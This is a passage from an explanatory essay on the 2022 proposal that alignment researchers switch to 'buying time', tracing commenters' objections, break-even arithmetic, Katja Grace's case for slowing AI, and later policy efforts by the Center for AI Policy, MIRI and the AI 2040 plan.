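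If opposition did hold back nuclear power, then public concern slowed a technology for decades, and someone who only wanted delay might call that a success. Habryka offered no figures on reactor safety, but the analogy supports his narrower claim that worried people can obtain rules that do not reduce the danger that worried them.

TW123 thought this was too pessimistic about safety culture, by which TW123 meant a set of habits:

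- expecting rare and unseen failures;
- distrusting simple explanations of what went wrong;
- watching closely for unexpected behaviour;
- adapting quickly when circumstances change;
- letting information travel through the whole organisation, outside the fixed reporting lines.

TW123 considered the spread of these habits almost entirely good. None of them requires a company to slow down, so a careful company can adopt them all without letting a careless one overtake it. But for the same reason, they may not buy any time.

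Habryka replied that "the real safety culture is just 'sanity'". He thought it was largely hopeless to try to make people care about safety if they could not follow a long argument or if their incentives discouraged new arguments. He also worried that advocates would measure success by how many people praised the alignment community and gave it resources. TW123 mostly agreed with his definition, but found it odd to dismiss actual resources. Both wanted developers to think more clearly about unlikely disasters, but they still disagreed about whether advocacy could achieve this.

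Other critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read headlines about AI as an existential threat, while a control group read none. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which worried people more than catastrophe did throughout. In one experiment, people rated the impact of present harms slightly lower after reading about extinction, but this did not recur in a larger follow-up. The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines,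 so they are weak evidence about the effects of years of campaigning.

The evidence on whether AI divides left and right varies by subject. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that left-right ideology did not strongly predict what kind of AI regulation people preferred. But Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divides in North America, which politicians could exploit. A campaign that starts with jobs because they get people's attention may therefore be choosing the more divisive subject. Engagious found that its message worked with both conservatives and liberals, although a focus group hears a message only once and without an opponent attacking it. For now, left and right do not seem to have split over AI safety itself. Habryka's prediction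 of infighting over who controls AI seems more accurate, because many critics see the safety proposals as a way for leading companies to protect themselves.

### Why one clumsy effort matters

Max Clarke thought research was the safer recommendation because failed research usually harms nobody. In a comment collected in *All of Max Clarke's Comments + Replies*, Clarke argued that a poor attempt to buy time can fail and also "preclude further coordination with mainstream ML". Some machine-learning researchers already despised anyone who seemed to be trying to slow them down, and each bad encounter makes the next person's job harder.

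Suppose 20 outreach teams each have a 5% chance of a blunder that makes a developer stop talking to outsiders. There is only a 36% chance that they all avoid one. If 20 research teams each have a 5% chance of a breakthrough, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and the other teams' failures don't undo the breakthrough. Adding people therefore helps research in a way that it may not help outreach. The calculation assumes that one mistake can ruin the relationship for everyone, which is an extreme version of Clarke's point. Developers kept working with METR and other outsiders through the disputes of the following years.

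Another commenter doubted that research was the safer choice, because many advances in capabilities had come from work that began as alignment research. For example, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to make systems do what people want, and OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT. Clarke accepted that technical alignment work can speed up AI, and someone in the same exchange found it surprisingly hard to think of ideas that would help alignment without also helping capabilities.

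If alignment research brings AGI forward, a researcher who switches to buying time needs to cause less delay to break even. Suppose a researcher's next ten years of work would have brought AGI forward by five days. Leaving research avoids that, so the break-even delay falls from 15 days to ten. If the work would have brought AGI forward by more than 15 days, even doing nothing would be better than continuing it.

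### How much risk is too much?

Suppose a project delays AGI by 30 days if it goes well, which is twice the break-even figure. If it also has a 40% chance of going badly and bringing AGI forward by 30 days, the average delay is

0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 30 = 6 days

and the project no longer makes up for the lost research. It still delays AGI on average, so a person who asked only whether it did more good than harm would go ahead.

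| Chance of backfiring | Average delay if backfiring costs 30 days | Average delay if backfiring costs 60 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30 days | 30 days |
| 10% | 24 days | 21 days |
| 25% | 15 days | 7.5 days |
| 40% | 6 days | −6 days |
| 50% | 0 days | −15 days |

If backfiring would do as much harm as success would do good, the switch is worthwhile only if the chance of backfiring is below 25%. If the harm would be twice as large as the benefit, the limit falls to about 17%. The limits are looser for a median researcher in a very unequal field, who needs to cause a delay of only about four days and could accept the average of six. But Habryka expected people outside the top percentiles to do the most damage, so those who give up the least research may also pose the greatest risk.

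Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities. TW123, who defended this kind of work, was unsure whether even trusted people's projects did good or harm. If that means the chance of backfiring is close to 50%, the average delay is close to zero, however large the possible gain.

The risk of backfiring must differ a lot between kinds of work. One reader who defended the authors noted that only their outreach proposals sounded like going around convincing others. Someone who runs an experiment can show a draft to a critic and drop it before anyone else sees it, but a bad meeting with the head of an AI company is over before anyone can correct it. A participant in the exchange with Clarke wanted "focus on low risk interventions first" in bold at the top, next to the charts, because the most careless readers would look at the pictures and skip the caveats.

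## Why was government left out, and what changed when it came in?

In 2022, Larsen and colleagues said little about governments. They explained that much of their thinking came from conversations with technical safety researchers, and acknowledged that governance specialists might already know some of what they were proposing.

### Twenty hours of homework

Jan Kulveit complained that the post reinvented AI governance, and gave examples of questions it had rediscovered, such as how all developers could slow down at a critical stage, and how to warn powerful people about AI without making them invest more in it. Kulveit also thought it a bad sign that people who wanted to solve hard coordination problems had apparently not coordinated with those already working on them.

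Oliver Habryka agreed with most of Kulveit's criticism, but he thought everyone was still so confused about governance that the newcomers could contribute without reading the existing work. He considered much of that work advocacy presented as inquiry. When a claim in a governance paper puzzled him, he often learned that the author had made it for political reasons and didn't believe it. This had happened more often than he had learned something useful from such papers. Kulveit replied that strategists should read the papers anyway, with the author's purpose in mind, because they would have to work among people whose incentives shape what they write.

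Mau suggested at least ten hours of reading and ten of conversation, on subjects such as the supply of computer chips, relations between the US and China, and how governments work. Habryka readily agreed, as long as nobody made it a condition for proposing plans. For the 90 researchers in the 2022 proposal, this would take 1,800 hours, about one person's working year. They would be giving up 900 researcher-years over a decade, so the time needed was no reason to skip this preparation.

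Mau's larger criticism was that the authors had overlooked some of the most promising ways to buy time. Mau worried that technical people dismissed government because they knew it only from the news. The US government had a discretionary budget of about $1.5 trillion a year and close ties to nearly every developed country, and the leading AI companies operated within its borders. If one leading company ignored every appeal to slow down, and the careful companies' lead was too short, government action might be the only way to buy enough time.

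A law could penalise a developer that races, which persuasion cannot do. But that doesn't mean a few alignment researchers can influence how a government uses its power, and many richer groups are also trying to do so.

### Why slowing AI had seemed unthinkable

Seven weeks after the first post, Katja Grace asked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) why people who feared extinction from AI had rarely considered slowing it down. Grace, who worked at the research group AI Impacts, thought they were more ambitious about technical problems than political ones. They would spend 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it delusional to expect large numbers of people to coordinate. Some associated slowing AI with terrorism or an impossibly perfect world treaty. Others didn't want to oppose technology, or hoped AI would arrive in time to extend their own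 lives.

Grace replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries restrict human cloning without having coordinated. Useful inventions can also go undeveloped for years without any restrictions. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. These examples show that economic pressure can be weaker than people assume. They are weaker evidence about a technology that several rich companies are already racing to build, and they leave out technologies that nobody managed to restrain.

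She also questioned whether AI development was an arms race. In her simplest model, two players each have ten units of wealth, and building AI costs one. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten, but if AI causes a catastrophe, both lose everything. With a 50% chance of catastrophe, building alone is worth −1 on average, so each player does best by copying the other. The same payoffs give these results for other probabilities:

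| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the middle row is an assurance game, so which game developers are playing depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Grace stressed that the payoffs were invented. If each player loses 100 units in a catastrophe instead of ten, the 45% threshold falls to about 8%. Grace reported that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%, so two well-informed developers could easily disagree about which game they were in.

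In a second model, players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and safety research also helps the rival, though only half as much. Grace described a case where the rival ignores safety and a player who works only on safety is certain to lose the race. Even if unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, that player does best to work only on safety, because this makes the rival much safer. This supports working on safety instead of racing, but it doesn't show that alignment researchers should leave safety research to try to buy time.

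Another objection was that campaigning for a slowdown would betray friends at AI companies. Grace answered that many of those friends feared AI too, and that nobody has a right to endanger the world. People outside the AI safety community could also campaign, since they had just as much at stake.

She also didn't think regulators had to understand AI, because ignorant regulation slows things down all the time. Habryka's warning about nuclear power is compatible with this, since he was asking whether rules make a technology safer, not whether they slow it down. But the 2022 argument depends on safety research continuing during the delay, so a clumsy rule that slowed alignment research as much as capabilities research would gain nothing, however long it lasted.

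The break-even arithmetic leaves out some of Grace's reasons to value a delay. Relations between countries change, and public opinion can shift within weeks, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic. A year's delay might therefore help people gain more time. If each year gained brings a one-in-three chance of another, an initial one-year delay becomes a year and a half on average. Grace tentatively favoured trying to slow AI, but her main claim was that the idea deserved serious thought.

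### From companies to Congress

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil had 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff, as he described in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (2023). He had sent a mass email to staffers who worked on technology and was surprised by how many answered. Most of the people he asked in AI governance had never spoken to a congressional staffer. He found that offices had few settled views on AI and seemed eager to learn.

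Many staffers asked Wasil for draft legislation. One commenter on his account said that until recently governance specialists had very few specific requests to make of governments. Another, who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018, warned that many staffers are hired for their skill at pretending to listen. Wasil thought he had mostly got offices to think more about AI and give it higher priority.

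He usually mentioned loss of control as one item in a longer list of dangers. In a later review, he placed more importance on explaining that AI could automate AI research and improve very suddenly. He also thought officials had become more willing to hear this explanation. He went on to work for several AI policy organisations.

Larsen founded one of them, the Center for AI Policy, which he announced in August 2023, less than ten months after the first post. It aimed to give the US government a "stop button for AI". Its proposed law would have created a federal authority to license advanced systems, monitor the hardware used to train them and shut down frontier development in an emergency. The Center told officials openly that it was worried about extinction. Its founders believed governments would probably have to prevent unsafe development for several years, which the 2022 posts had left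 companies to do voluntarily.

The Center closed in 2025 after running out of money. *The Center for AI Policy has shut down* (2025), a former staff member's account, reports 406 meetings with congressional staffers in two years. Three offices accepted changes to draft bills, and the Center endorsed about a dozen other bills. It also held an event where researchers demonstrated dangerous AI behaviour to staffers and a member of Congress, applying one of the 2022 methods to a new audience. Congress did not pass the licensing law. The former staff member said nobody really knew how much the Center had achieved, but thought it had been building relationships that would have mattered more later.

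The account blames the closure partly on hasty hiring, gaps in technical expertise and disagreements that led two founding members to leave early. It also says funders set too high a bar for advocacy. They worried, among other things, that a weak group might use up time that officials could have given to a better one. The former staff member replied that a good meeting makes an office more interested in the subject. Both could be true, but the funders' concern is hard to dismiss, because one meeting could use all the time a staffer has to think about AI in a year. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's first legislative director, estimated that time at only 20 to 30 minutes for an average staffer.

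Wasil and Larsen both turned to government within a year of the 2022 argument. Jimenez's later career is harder to trace. None of the three seems to have published a retrospective on the argument, so their later choices are the best evidence of what they came to think.

### A research institute changes course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went further than any individual. In a January 2024 strategy update, it ranked policy and communications above research. Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood such systems far better. If that was politically impossible, MIRI wanted governments to prepare an "off switch" for later use.

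MIRI gave two main reasons for shifting to communications and policy. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, having concluded in 2020 that its own main research push had largely failed. It had also become more hopeful about politics. GPT-4 had impressed its staff, but so had the public's reaction to warnings about extinction. The US Senate majority leader opened a forum there by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called broad public communication and policy change its new top priority. In May, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy that aimed to shut down frontier AI development. By the end of the year, a member of its communications team said it still did some alignment research, though much less than before.

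This resembles the switch Larsen and colleagues recommended, and Larsen had worked at MIRI. But MIRI's explanation does not mention their posts, and its reasons differ. Larsen and colleagues wanted to give alignment researchers more time. Two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, thought people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence and should first find ways to make human minds more capable, so the number of alignment researchers who benefit from a delay hardly mattered to them.

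Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI's advantage lay in research, especially technical work that regulators could use. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from substantial regulation, a position close to the 2022 view. One reader objected that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that great conceptual advances often come suddenly. If so, MIRI had given up on research when people had done very little of it. But the objection supports more attempts by people with new ideas, and MIRI had already lost faith in its own ideas.

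### Slowing AI until 2040

Larsen later joined the AI Futures Project, a research organisation led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given feedback on the first 2022 post. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Larsen was then the lead author of the project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a recommended scenario, called Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

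| | Who has to act | Main method | Intended delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 2022 posts | AI companies | Persuasion and voluntary policies | Up to several years |
| Center for AI Policy, 2023 | US government | Licences, monitoring and emergency shutdowns | Several years |
| MIRI, 2024 | Major governments | An international halt | Until understanding improves drastically |
| Plan A, 2026 | US and China | A verified agreement | About ten years |

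Plan A keeps the original purpose of buying time to solve alignment. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say it would do this by slowing development for roughly a decade. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists buying time as the first of four principles. That principle would prohibit sudden leaps driven by automated AI research.

Two of the other principles reverse what Larsen wanted in 2022, when he and his co-authors asked companies to publish less and he hoped that the major developers would merge. Under Plan A, frontier training centres publish their methods, and companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability. The change makes sense once governments enforce a limit, because openness then helps each side check that the other is complying, and a published technique does less to speed up the race. Without an enforced limit,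 secrecy is among the few ways to slow a rival down.

The ten-year delay also changes how much switching must achieve to break even. A technical researcher who switched in 2026 would give up about four years of work before 2030. With 620 people in the field, that researcher would break even by raising the chance of a ten-year delay by one in 1,550. If 100 people switched, together they would have to raise it by nearly eight percentage points. That could be worth attempting, but if they failed, the field would be a sixth smaller and have no extra time.

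The plan in *AI 2040* needs an agreement between two rival governments by 2029. One reader thought the plan assumed that politicians would come to see AI as the safety community does. The reader expected a frightened government to consider taking over the AI companies, and a government that owned them might not want to slow down.

### Too many researchers, again?

By 2025 people were applying the 2022 argument to governance, saying that the field had too many researchers and too few advocates. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), Green-Lowe estimated that there were three governance researchers for every advocate, and called the ratio backwards. He thought developers' bad incentives were already well understood, and that changing them took political effort. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the think tank CeSIA, agreed in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*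 (2026). He cited Green-Lowe's count of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates in the US, and wanted at least as many advocates as researchers. About 73 researchers would have to become advocates to make the numbers equal, which is close to the 90 in the original proposal.

Segerie acknowledged that the 2022 post had made an earlier version of his case. He thought the community had been reasonable to reject it at the time because outreach could backfire, but he believed two years of meeting officials had given him better evidence. Most of the senior policymakers he met had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. In Canada, one ControlAI employee persuaded a cross-party group of members of parliament to sign a statement, and hearings on superintelligence followed.

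Segerie reported that only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". A reader used an AI model to search for the idea instead of the word, and found 108 submissions that raised loss of control or similar dangers. Segerie replied that only about ten of those described a threat to humanity's existence. He and Green-Lowe had both run organisations that needed money for advocacy, a conflict of interest that Segerie stated openly.

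In reply to people who would rather wait for a disaster to persuade governments, Segerie argued that officials act on a disaster only if they already understand what it means. The AI companies' quick response to the attack on Hugging Face is therefore a poor guide to how an unprepared government would react.

Advocacy has become a more established career since 2022. The careers charity 80,000 Hours now describes advocacy jobs in *AI safety advocacy* and considers policy advocacy particularly important. But a ratio of researchers to advocates doesn't show which group is scarcer, and the line between them is unclear. The staffers who met Wasil wanted draft laws, which somebody has to research and write. *AI 2027* came from a research organisation, but one participant in the debate called it an advocacy document because it was written to persuade. Larsen left technical research for advocacy,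 then went back to a research organisation to work out what governments should do.
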